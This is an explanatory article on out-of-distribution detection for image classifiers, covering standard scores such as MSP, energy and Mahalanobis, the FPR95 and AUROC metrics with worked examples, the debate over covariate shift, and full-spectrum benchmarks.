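# Full-spectrum and model-specific out-of-distribution detection

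## How a standard out-of-distribution detector works and is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs that a trained classifier should not classify. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, then assigns one of those classes to every picture it receives, including pictures of things not on the list. An OOD detector is a second, usually much simpler procedure that runs alongside the classifier and accepts or rejects each input. Researchers want such detectors wherever a confident wrong answer could cause harm, as in medical diagnosis or driving.

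Definitions of what the detector should reject differ. In the standard test, it should reject objects of unknown classes. Full-spectrum detection also tests it on familiar objects in an unfamiliar form, such as a drawing of a dog when the training data held only photographs, and requires it to accept them. In model-specific detection, the detector should accept an input if the classifier at hand labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, regardless of where the input came from. Both proposals reuse the standard test's scores and metrics and much of its data.

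### The classifier and its fixed list

Take a small classifier with three classes, dog, wolf and horse, and suppose its makers trained it on photographs. It processes an image in two stages. Most of the network turns the pixels into a feature vector h, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. The last layer then computes one number per class, called a logit:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here wₖ and bₖ are weights that the network learned for class k. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities:

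pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest probability is the answer. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed classes, with no share left for "something else", so a picture of an accordion is labeled a dog, a wolf or a horse. The confidence can also be high, because the exponential turns a lead of 5 between two logits into a ratio of about 148 between two probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a crab that a model may confidently label "clapping".

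A new dog photograph from the same source as the training pictures is an in-distribution (ID) input. In practice, ID inputs are the test split of the training dataset. A pencil sketch of a dog is a covariate-shifted input because it belongs to a known class but looks different from the training data. The accordion is a novel-class input. Its class is missing from the list, so no answer can be right. Researchers call this kind of change semantic shift. They disagree about what a detector should do with the sketch, and the standard test contains no covariate-shifted inputs.

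### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score S(x), which gives each input one number, and a cut-off τ. It accepts x if S(x) > τ and rejects it otherwise. Users normally set τ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples. Training the classifier on outliers as well is an alternative, but Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) point out in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that the possible outliers are endless. Most popular detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they use a finished classifier without retraining it, so its accuracy doesn't change.

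Two numbers summarise how well a score separates the inputs that should be accepted from those that should be rejected. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of inputs wrongly accepted, out of those that should be rejected, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the inputs that should be accepted. Lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random input that should be accepted scores higher than a random input that should be rejected, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It doesn't require choosing a threshold.

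Suppose a test has twenty ID images and twenty novel-class images. One ID image scores 2, one scores 5, and the other eighteen score 9 or more. Of the novel-class images, six score 1, six score 3 and eight score 7.

- **FPR95:** The highest cut-off that still accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images lies just below 5. The eight novel-class images at 7 pass as well, so FPR95 is 8/20, or 40%.
- **AUROC:** There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The eighteen strong ID images win all 360 of theirs, the image at 5 wins 12 and the image at 2 wins 6. AUROC is 378/400, or 94.5%.

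The same detector looks excellent on AUROC and poor on FPR95. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. If the ID image that scored 5 had scored 8, FPR95 would drop to zero, while AUROC would rise by only two points, to 96.5%. Real tests use thousands of images, so a single image matters far less, but a tail of low ID scores has the same effect.

Papers differ in which inputs they score higher and which they call positive, so a reader comparing them needs to check both first. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives ID inputs the higher score and calls them positive. Wang and colleagues give OOD inputs the higher score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that most recent work follows, also scores OOD inputs higher and calls them positive. Flipping both the sign and the groups leaves AUROC unchanged, as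 Hendrycks and Gimpel note, but it changes FPR95. With novel-class inputs as the positive group, FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the novel ones. In the example above, the cut-off would have to rise to 7, and FPR95 would be 10% instead of 40%. From here on, including in formulas from papers that use a different convention, a higher score always means accept, and the positive group is always the inputs that the detector should accept.

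### Six standard scores

The oldest of the six is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's own confidence in its answer:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that this number is unreliable on its own, as the noise example shows. They also observed that it tends to be higher for ID inputs than for OOD ones, and this difference is enough for a detector to work.

The maximum logit leaves out the softmax:

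S(x) = maxₖ zₖ

The maximum logit measures how strongly the image matches its best class, regardless of the other classes' scores. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes. Many of those classes look alike, so the softmax spreads probability over several of them, and MSP is low even for an ordinary photograph. On a scene classifier with 365 classes, replacing MSP with the maximum logit cut average FPR95 from 53.0% to 36.6%, but most of that gain came from one test set of computer-generated blobs. On real scenes from unseen categories, the hardest of the five test sets, FPR95 was 88% with MSP and 89% with the maximum logit.

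The energy score of Liu and colleagues adds up the evidence for all known classes:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy score takes its name from physics, where the free energy is the negative of this score. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, and Liu and colleagues use this identity to explain what is wrong with MSP. Both the maximum logit and the energy score tend to be larger for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal.

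A hand calculation makes the difference concrete. Let the three-class network produce these logits for a dog photograph that looks a little like a wolf, and for the accordion:

| Input | Logits (dog, wolf, horse) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | (8, 7, 2) | 0.730 | 8 | 8.32 |
| Accordion | (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 5 | 5.01 |

For the dog, the exponentials are about 2981, 1097 and 7, which sum to 4085. MSP is 2981/4085, or about 0.73, and energy is log 4085, or about 8.3. For the accordion, the exponentials are about 148.4, 1 and 1, so MSP is 148.4/150.4, or about 0.99, and energy is log 150.4, or about 5.0. MSP ranks the accordion above the dog, so no MSP cut-off can accept the dog and reject the accordion. The other two scores correctly rank the dog higher.

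These logits are invented, but Liu and colleagues give a real example of a similar problem. Their network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energy scores for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

Maximum logit and energy can also disagree. An input with logits (4.5, 4.5, 4) has a lower maximum than the accordion but a higher energy score, 5.46, because its logits are flatter. This is not obviously an advantage for energy, since *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that OOD inputs also have flatter logits, with a lower top logit and higher logits for the classes not chosen.

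All three scores use only the logits. The last layer usually has fewer outputs than inputs, so the features can change without changing any logit. The remaining scores use the feature vector.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far the features lie from the nearest class, using the Mahalanobis distance:

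S(x) = maxₖ −(h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of the training images of class k, and C is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. An input scores high if its feature vector is close to the average for some class. C⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where the training features vary little. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the novel inputs, this score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for MSP. Slightly perturbing each input and combining scores from several layers reduced it to 3.6%.

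ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, corrects the energy score with information from the features:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − α · r(x)

According to *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023), the idea is that meaningful features lie in a low-dimensional space, while the features of OOD inputs also extend outside it. Wang and colleagues compute this space from the main directions of variation in the training features, after shifting the origin so that the bias terms bₖ vanish. The residual r(x) is the length of the part of h outside this space. The constant α puts the two terms on the same scale and equals the average maximum logit divided by the average residual, both over training images. In the original presentation, α · r(x) is the logit of an extra, "virtual" class, and the score is that class's softmax probability, which gives the same ranking in reverse.

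GradNorm, from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, looks more exotic than it is. It takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the uniform distribution u to the softmax output p. It then measures how steeply that divergence changes with the last layer's weights W:

S(x) = ‖∂KL(u ‖ p)/∂W‖₁

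No training takes place, and the gradient simplifies to a product:

S(x) = (1/K) · Σᵢ|hᵢ| · Σⱼ|1 − K·pⱼ|

GradNorm gives an input a high score when its features are large and its softmax output is far from uniform. The softmax factor behaves much like MSP. It is 3.92 for the accordion in the table and 2.38 for the dog, so GradNorm ranks the dog higher only if the dog's features are at least 1.65 times as large. Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its FPR95 averaged 54.7% over four sets of novel images, compared with 71.0% for energy and 77.0% for MSP. The Mahalanobis score, which is strong on small images, did worse than MSP, at 81.7%.

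### How one of two tasks became a field

Hendrycks and Gimpel set out to predict whether a classifier will misclassify a test example and whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They used MSP for both tasks. On CIFAR-10, it separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

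OOD detection then grew into a field of its own. Liang and colleagues addressed only OOD detection, and reported cutting the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) start their list of notable OOD methods with MSP, followed by eight from the next five years. Error detection continued separately as misclassification detection and selective classification.

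The split left it unclear whether the in-distribution group includes test images that the classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the group in one place as the correctly classified test images, and in their image experiments as all test images. The field adopted the second definition. A ResNet-50, the network most papers use, labels about 76% of ImageNet test images correctly, so it misclassifies nearly a quarter of the images that a standard detector has to accept.

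Some detectors' scores depend heavily on whether the classifier is right. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. MSP separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified ID images from OOD images with only 67.7%. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, scored 89.7% on both. It detected the classifier's errors no better than chance (50.0%), but ignoring whether the classifier is right helps a detector on the standard test.

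### The standard test

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then use that dataset's held-out test images as the ID group and images from other datasets with no classes in common as the group to reject. They compute the score for every image and report AUROC and FPR95.

They also sort the novel-class images by difficulty. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD images barely resemble it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count other pictures of everyday objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that nearness in meaning is hard to define, so they grouped the datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly reflects which datasets were hard for detectors at the time.

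*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls near-OOD the hardest regime and the most important for safety. It also documents a flaw in some evaluations, which relabel a training class as "OOD" but leave its images in the data used to fit the detector. The results then reflect this leak rather than the detector's quality.

Zhang and colleagues ran all six scores under the same conditions. The figures are AUROC in per cent, averaged over the datasets in each group:

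| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 73.0 | 90.3 |

The large gains reported in the original papers mostly do not carry over to other settings. GradNorm does well on far-OOD images for ImageNet but is barely better than chance on CIFAR-10. ViM leads this group of six on far-OOD images but falls behind plain MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The three logit scores are within a point of one another in that near-OOD test. Krumpl and colleagues held the architecture fixed and found that the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector with training recipe explained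 another 21%, more than either the detector or the recipe explained alone. A score that works on one network may therefore do badly on another with the same architecture and training images.

Some test images labeled as novel show known classes. Wang and colleagues point out that a popular texture dataset includes the category "bubbly", while "bubble" is an ImageNet class. The test penalizes a detector for correctly accepting such an image. Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO dataset by checking every image for known classes.

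The opposite error also occurs, where ImageNet test images show something outside the thousand classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) checked the test images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class. They found 655 such errors and used them as a new set of OOD images. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, but is labelled "electric ray". With one strong recent classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, FPR95 was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set. The best system they tried, a vision-language model that also compared images against an AI-generated list of similar classes outside the thousand, still accepted 51% of the new images.

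The choice of metric also affects which dataset looks harder. The hardest of the older datasets had an FPR95 of 48.2%, almost 17 points better than the new set's, but its AUROC was slightly worse, at 83.3% against 84.2%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that the older sets are easier partly because their images come from outside the ImageNet collection process. These images may differ from ImageNet pictures in appearance as well as in class, so a detector can score well by responding to appearance. The 655 images went through the same collection process as the ID images, which removes most of that cue. However, human annotators also once mistook them for ImageNet classes, which would make them hard even without the change in collection process, so the 65% does not measure how much detectors relied on appearance.

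## Should a known object in an unfamiliar form be accepted?

A detector in use will receive sketches, blurred photographs and night scenes of known classes, although the standard test leaves them out. Researchers disagree about whether it should accept these images, partly because they use similar-sounding definitions of semantic and covariate shift that put some images in different categories.

### The two shifts as changes in probability

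Let P(X, Y) be the joint distribution of images X and labels Y. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which images occur, and P(Y | X) describes which label belongs to a given image. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. If the users of the dog, wolf and horse classifier switch from photographs to pencil sketches, the images change, but a sketched dog still has the label "dog".

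Semantic shift is harder to write down. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define it as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays fixed. Taken literally, this describes the same pictures with new labels, but an accordion is a new picture as well as a new label. It is more accurate to let P(X) and P(Y) both change. Suppose the three classes were equally common in training, and a quarter of the images in use show accordions. P(accordion) has risen from 0 to 1/4, and P(X) has to change with it, because

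P(X) = Σᵧ P(X | y) · P(y)

With the sketches, P(Y) can stay at one third per class while P(X) changes completely. A change in P(Y) doesn't prove there is a new class, since horses also become more common if the classifier moves to a riding school. Semantic shift means that a label outside the list has nonzero probability. But the detector receives only X, and the distribution of X changes both with sketches of known classes and with new classes.

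The definition of covariate shift also has a gap, because training data determine P(Y | X) only for the sorts of images they contain. If they contain no sketches, the claim that a sketch of a dog keeps the label "dog" rests on people recognising it as one. That is usually good enough, but it fails for images that people can't recognise.

Wang, Vaze and Han also distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift without using conditional probabilities. Every image has semantic attributes, which determine its class, and covariate attributes, which can vary without changing the class. Semantic shift changes the distribution of the semantic attributes, covariate shift changes the distribution of the covariate attributes, and the two form perpendicular axes. For a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift, a car at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle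 at night is both.

Semantic and covariate shift are less independent in collected images. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted 11.6 million pictures from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet-1K, into eight levels of each shift. They found 38,703 pictures with the largest shift of both kinds, but only 898 with the largest semantic shift and the smallest covariate shift, and none with the smallest semantic shift and the largest covariate shift. New objects tend to appear in new styles, the same confound that Rozumnyi and colleagues suspected in the older test sets.

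### A definition by density

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one. A distribution P_OOD is out-of-distribution relative to P_ID if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region D of image–label pairs such that

P_OOD(D) > δ, and P_ID(D) < ε for every ε > 0

One example is a car shown to a classifier of animals. A single region has to satisfy the second condition for every ε, so practically all of the new distribution must lie in a region with zero probability under P_ID.

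Dog sketches meet this condition. If the ID data are all photographs, the region "sketches of dogs, wolves and horses" contains all of the new distribution and none of the old, so the sketches are as much OOD as the accordion is. Zhang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Elsewhere in the same paper they count covariate-shifted images as ID because the labels are on the list, and they write that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. The accordion is OOD under both their density definition and their label rule, but the sketch is OOD only under the density definition. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) accept what density implies, placing covariate-shifted inputs outside the region that ID data occupy and calling them OOD.

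The requirement of exactly zero is also too strict. Two bell curves a hundred standard deviations apart still overlap slightly everywhere, so neither is OOD relative to the other. A stream of half ordinary dog photographs and half accordion photographs isn't OOD either, because half of it falls where ID images occur. Replacing zero with a small number would solve the first problem, but someone would have to choose the number. The second problem would remain, because the definition applies to whole distributions, while a detector judges one image at a time.

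It is also hard to say when a single image lies "inside" the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images almost never lie inside it in the geometric sense of being a weighted average of training images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images themselves are unambiguously ID.

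### Hard cases

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the problem by brightening CIFAR-10 test images and measuring the accuracy of one ResNet-34. Factor 1 leaves the images as they are. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and give the cost, per 1,000 images, of accepting or rejecting all of them:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Wrong answers let through if all accepted | Right answers lost if all rejected |
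|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 63 | 937 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 196 | 804 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 448 | 552 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 621 | 379 |

Nothing in the series marks the point where the images become OOD. Guérin and colleagues mention one unambiguous rule, which counts a set of images as OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a limit chosen in advance. The images at factor 2 just pass with a limit of 80% but fail with 85%. But the rule depends on the classifier and doesn't settle what to do with any single image. The ResNet-34 still recognised one cat at factor 4 and misclassified one frog before any brightening. Model-specific detection, the subject of a later section, starts from this observation.

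Extreme brightening can put an image's label in doubt. If brightening multiplies each pixel value and caps the result at 255, a factor of 4 turns every value above 63 into 255, and only the darkest parts keep any detail. Guérin and colleagues ask whether the brightest version of one dog image is still a dog. The dataset lists it as one because someone labelled the original. If no viewer could tell what the brightened image shows, P(Y | X) has changed, since the probability is spread over several classes. The shift then no longer fits the definition of covariate shift, but it doesn't introduce a new class either.

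Whether a new breed of a known species counts as a novel class depends on the classifier's classes. The dog, wolf and horse classifier can correctly label an unfamiliar breed as a dog, so the photograph shows a covariate shift at most, but it shows a novel class to a classifier whose classes are individual breeds. Long and colleagues find similar problems in existing benchmarks, where "African bush elephant" can count as novel although "African elephant" is a known class. A picture labelled "athlete" can also count as novel although the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, another known class.

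A picture of an accordion on the lawn where the training dogs were photographed is mostly familiar, but the label rule rejects it because "accordion" is not on the class list. Wang, Vaze and Han use the opposite case, a dataset called Waterbirds that pastes known birds onto new backgrounds, as an example of covariate shift. The amount of change in the pixels is therefore a poor guide to whether the class has changed. If a dog is lying next to the accordion, "dog" becomes a correct answer, and whether to accept the picture depends on which object the user is asking about.

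Long and colleagues treat this problem as a sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains someone can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. They suggest measuring how far an image has shifted instead of looking for a boundary. Their Incremental Shift benchmark does this with CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared feature space. Because captions are easy to edit, they wrote some that differed only in the object and others that differed only in the style. From these they learned a rotation of the feature space that puts object information in one half of the features and style information in the other. They then applied the rotation to images and measured each image's distance from its tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image, separately in each half. They divided the distances in each half into eight levels, and the combinations give 64 subsets.

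The separation works fairly well. Using only the object half of its features, CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet-1K test images correctly, compared with 70.1% using the full features and 7.3% using only the style half.

Long and colleagues then ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50, using each subset in turn as the group to reject. For most detectors, AUROC rose steadily with semantic shift, by nearly 40 points from the lowest level to the highest. Covariate shift had a smaller effect and made the images slightly harder to reject. MSP, for example, lost about two points of AUROC per level.

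The effect reversed for several detectors on a second set of computer-generated images in much stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs. The Mahalanobis score gained 2.9 points per level of covariate shift on this set. Long and colleagues conclude that some detectors respond to extreme style as if it were new content. This helped those detectors in the test because every image in the set was supposed to be rejected. If dogs were a known class, the same response would make them reject a paper cut-out of a dog.

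The benchmark replaces a yes-or-no label with a graded one, but a detector in use still has to accept or reject each input. Long and colleagues also assume that a good detector tracks semantic shift and is little affected by covariate shift, which already favors accepting a sketch of a known object.

### Leave them out, reject them or accept them

The best reason to leave covariate-shifted images out of the test is that a single score would combine two abilities and hide how good the detector is at each. Wang, Vaze and Han measured the abilities separately, using the maximum logit of a ResNet-50. The maximum logit separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from artistic renditions of known classes with an AUROC of 86.7%, and from corrupted photographs with 67.9%. For photographs of new classes, the AUROC was 80.3% on an easy set and 75.1% on a hard one. A pooled figure would have concealed that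 this detector is better at detecting artistic renditions of known classes than photographs of new ones. But if covariate-shifted images are left out of testing altogether, nobody will have checked how the threshold handles sketches when the detector is in use.

Generalized ODIN, a detector that Hsu and colleagues published in 2020, follows the second policy, which is to detect and reject covariate shift. According to Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, the detector replaces the classifier's usual output layer with one that splits the output into two scores, one for semantic shift and one for covariate shift. Hsu and colleagues tested it on changes of domain, such as between photographs and sketches.

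Viviers and colleagues make the strongest case for rejection. A change in noise or lighting can degrade a classifier's predictions without warning, and in some specialised imaging it can mean that the imaging equipment is failing. An engineer would want to know about a failing sensor even while the classifier's predictions are still accurate. Viviers and colleagues therefore designed their detector, CovariateFlow, to work without the classifier. They also object that if detection relied on the classifier, each model would reject different images from the same dataset. CovariateFlow divides an image into coarse structure and fine detail and learns which detail normally accompanies which structure.

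Their argument applies better to faults than to style. They define covariate shift within a domain as a change in fine detail given the coarse structure, with the distribution of coarse structure unchanged. Strong brightening alters the coarse structure too, so even the CIFAR-10 series falls outside that definition. Blanket rejection also discards mostly correct answers when the classifier copes well. At brightness factor 2, it discards about four correct answers for every wrong one it stops.

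Jaziri and colleagues agree that covariate-shifted inputs are OOD but think rejecting them is too crude. An operator might clean up a noisy image, discard a useless one, or retrain the classifier on a new kind of picture, but often can't tell from a single score which to do. Jaziri and colleagues prove that two different shifts can produce the same distribution of scores whenever different images share the same score. A low score may therefore come from a sketch of a known object or from an unknown object, such as an accordion.

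Zhang and colleagues defend the third policy, acceptance. They argue that a person sorting pictures into dogs and cars would not mark an oddly rendered dog as unknown. They also argue that users normally ignore or distrust an answer when the detector flags the input, so flagging these images wastes whatever ability the classifier has to handle them. Full-spectrum benchmarks, described in the next section, use this policy in their scoring.

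The first argument is convincing about what the picture shows, but it doesn't establish that the classifier can classify it correctly. The second argument depends on the classifier's accuracy, so it is strong at brightness factor 2 and weak at factor 4, where 62% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

### Ink on skin

The best examples against acceptance come from medical imaging. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that a change of appearance can make a task impossible even when the classes stay the same. An artefact may hide or distort the signs that a diagnosis depends on, and the classifier may still give a confident answer. They see a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that invalidate the task, with no agreed boundary. They also list Zhang and colleagues among those who treat covariate shift as OOD,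 which is true of the density definition but not of the label rule.

One study trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without rulers, ink or colour charts, then tested them on photographs with ink marks or charts. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. A detector that accepts all such images would let many of these errors through.

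Rejecting them was also difficult. The Mahalanobis score separated clean images from images with red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, with an AUROC of 77.0%. For green, purple and black ink, the AUROC was only 63.6%. With MSP, it hardly differed, at 69.8% for red ink and 68.7% for the other colours. Across 40 detectors and three datasets, most detectors did better when the artefact resembled the part of the image that the classifier had learned to use. Anthony and colleagues named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit.

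Two further experiments make it less likely that the effect comes from some other difference between the photographs. In one, the researchers recoloured the charts digitally and found the same pattern. In the other, they trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and added a small square covering 1% of each test image. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell by 6.3% on average as the square went from bright to dark. After they darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, dark squares became easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.3% as the square went from dark to bright.

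The C⁻¹ term in the Mahalanobis score may be one reason for the gap, because it gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary widely. Anthony and colleagues found that ink colour tends to lie along those directions (a rank correlation of 0.47). Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors.

The size of the effect on real ink is less certain than its existence. Only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple. The researchers also picked the best settings for each type of artefact separately, which a hospital could not do for an artefact it had never seen. At some network layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

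Those who favour acceptance reply, as Anthony and colleagues acknowledge, that a model should generalise to every covariate shift and that detectors should look only for new classes. On this view, ink beside a lesion doesn't change the diagnosis, so a classifier that loses 20 points because of it is poor and needs better training. Anthony and colleagues answer that privacy and the difficulty of collecting medical images make it impractical to cover every artefact in advance. Training with random colour changes is an easy substitute, but the strong version lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points and did not reliably make detection more even across colours.

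Both sides can be right, depending on the photograph. Ink that covers the lesion removes the evidence, while ink beside it leaves the evidence intact, and the reported accuracy losses average over whatever mix of the two the dataset contains. These networks do badly on inked skin, but a better network might not, so the losses are a stronger reason to reject the images for these classifiers than for all classifiers. Even for these classifiers, the Mahalanobis score is an unreliable guide to which images to reject, because its AUROC across ink colours correlated only weakly (0.39) with the loss of accuracy.

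Whether ink is covariate or semantic shift also depends on the task. In the same study, ink on skin counts as covariate shift because the lesion is still malignant or benign. Ink on factory-made pills and metal nuts counts as semantic shift because the classes are types of defect, and an ink mark is a new type.

The disagreement is deeper when the classifier is right by chance, which happens easily with only two classes. Anthony and colleagues would still reject a correctly labelled photograph if the lesion were hidden, while model-specific detection accepts it because the label is correct.

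## Full-spectrum detection: the rule and its benchmarks

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022; journal version 2023) turned the policy of acceptance into a test. Under its rule, a detector should accept any image whose class is on the classifier's list, however the image looks, and reject all others. The rule applies whether or not the classifier then labels the image correctly.

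They argue that the usual alternatives, leaving out covariate-shifted images or treating them as OOD, contradict machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. Their tests therefore include covariate-shifted images among those that should score high, while near-OOD and far-OOD images should still score low.

### How the larger accept side changes the metrics

Adding images to the accept side changes both metrics, even if the classifier, the detector and the novel-class images stay the same. The worked example in the first section had twenty ID images and twenty novel-class images, with an FPR95 of 40% and an AUROC of 94.5%. Suppose the test also includes twenty sketches of known classes, of which four score 2, six score 4 and ten score 8.

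- **FPR95:** The detector now has to accept 38 of 40 images. Five of the 40 score 2 (one photograph and four sketches), so the cut-off has to drop from just below 5 to just below 2. The six novel-class images at 3 then pass along with the eight at 7, and FPR95 rises to 14/20, or 70%.
- **AUROC:** The sketches win 296 of their 400 pairs. With the photographs' 378 wins, that makes 674 out of 800, or 84.3%.

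The new AUROC is an average of the photographs' 94.5% and the sketches' 74%. In general, if n₁ ordinary images have an AUROC of A₁ against the novel-class images, and n₂ covariate-shifted images have an AUROC of A₂, then

AUROC = (n₁·A₁ + n₂·A₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The sizes of the datasets act as weights, so a benchmark with more sketches gives a different result for the same detector.

FPR95 also becomes harder to relate to actual use. Only someone who already has covariate-shifted images can lower the cut-off to let 95% of the larger group pass. A user who sets it on ordinary test images would leave it just below 5, where the detector accepts the same 40% of novel-class images as before and rejects half of the sketches. A detector with a very high full-spectrum FPR95 may therefore still stop most new objects in use, while rejecting many known ones.

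### Digits, objects and chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues built three benchmarks:

| | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 from MNIST | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 4,944 chest X-rays from one Spanish collection |
| Accept: ordinary | 10,000 from MNIST | 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | X-rays from the same collection |
| Accept: covariate-shifted | 26,032 from SVHN, 9,298 from USPS | 10,000 from ImageNet, plus corrupted CIFAR-10 | 243 and 132 X-rays from two other sources |
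| Reject: near-OOD | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 544 CT images, 200 bone X-rays |
| Reject: far-OOD | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, scenes | MNIST, FashionMNIST, textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, textures, Tiny ImageNet |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits on a plain background, USPS of handwritten digits from mail, and SVHN of colour photographs of house numbers. The near-OOD images for DIGITS show letters (notMNIST) and clothes (FashionMNIST) in much the same visual style as MNIST. OBJECTS matches each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with five ImageNet classes, so that floatplanes and warplanes, for example, count as airplanes.

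They trained a small network, LeNet-5, on the digits and a ResNet-18 on each of the other two sets. The full-spectrum AUROC of three standard scores, in per cent, was:

| Score | DIGITS, near | DIGITS, far | OBJECTS, near | OBJECTS, far | COVID, near | COVID, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 36.1 | 54.9 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 21.7 | 29.7 |
| Energy | 31.6 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.8 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |

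The drop is clearest on DIGITS, where Yang and colleagues also ran the standard test. MSP's mean near-OOD AUROC was 96.06% in the standard test and 36.12% when USPS and SVHN images also counted as acceptable. The 96.06% looks slightly wrong, because the results for the two near-OOD datasets (88.8% and 99.4%) average 94.1%, but the drop is about 60 points either way. At the threshold that accepts 95% of all digits, MSP also accepted 99.97% of the notMNIST letters.

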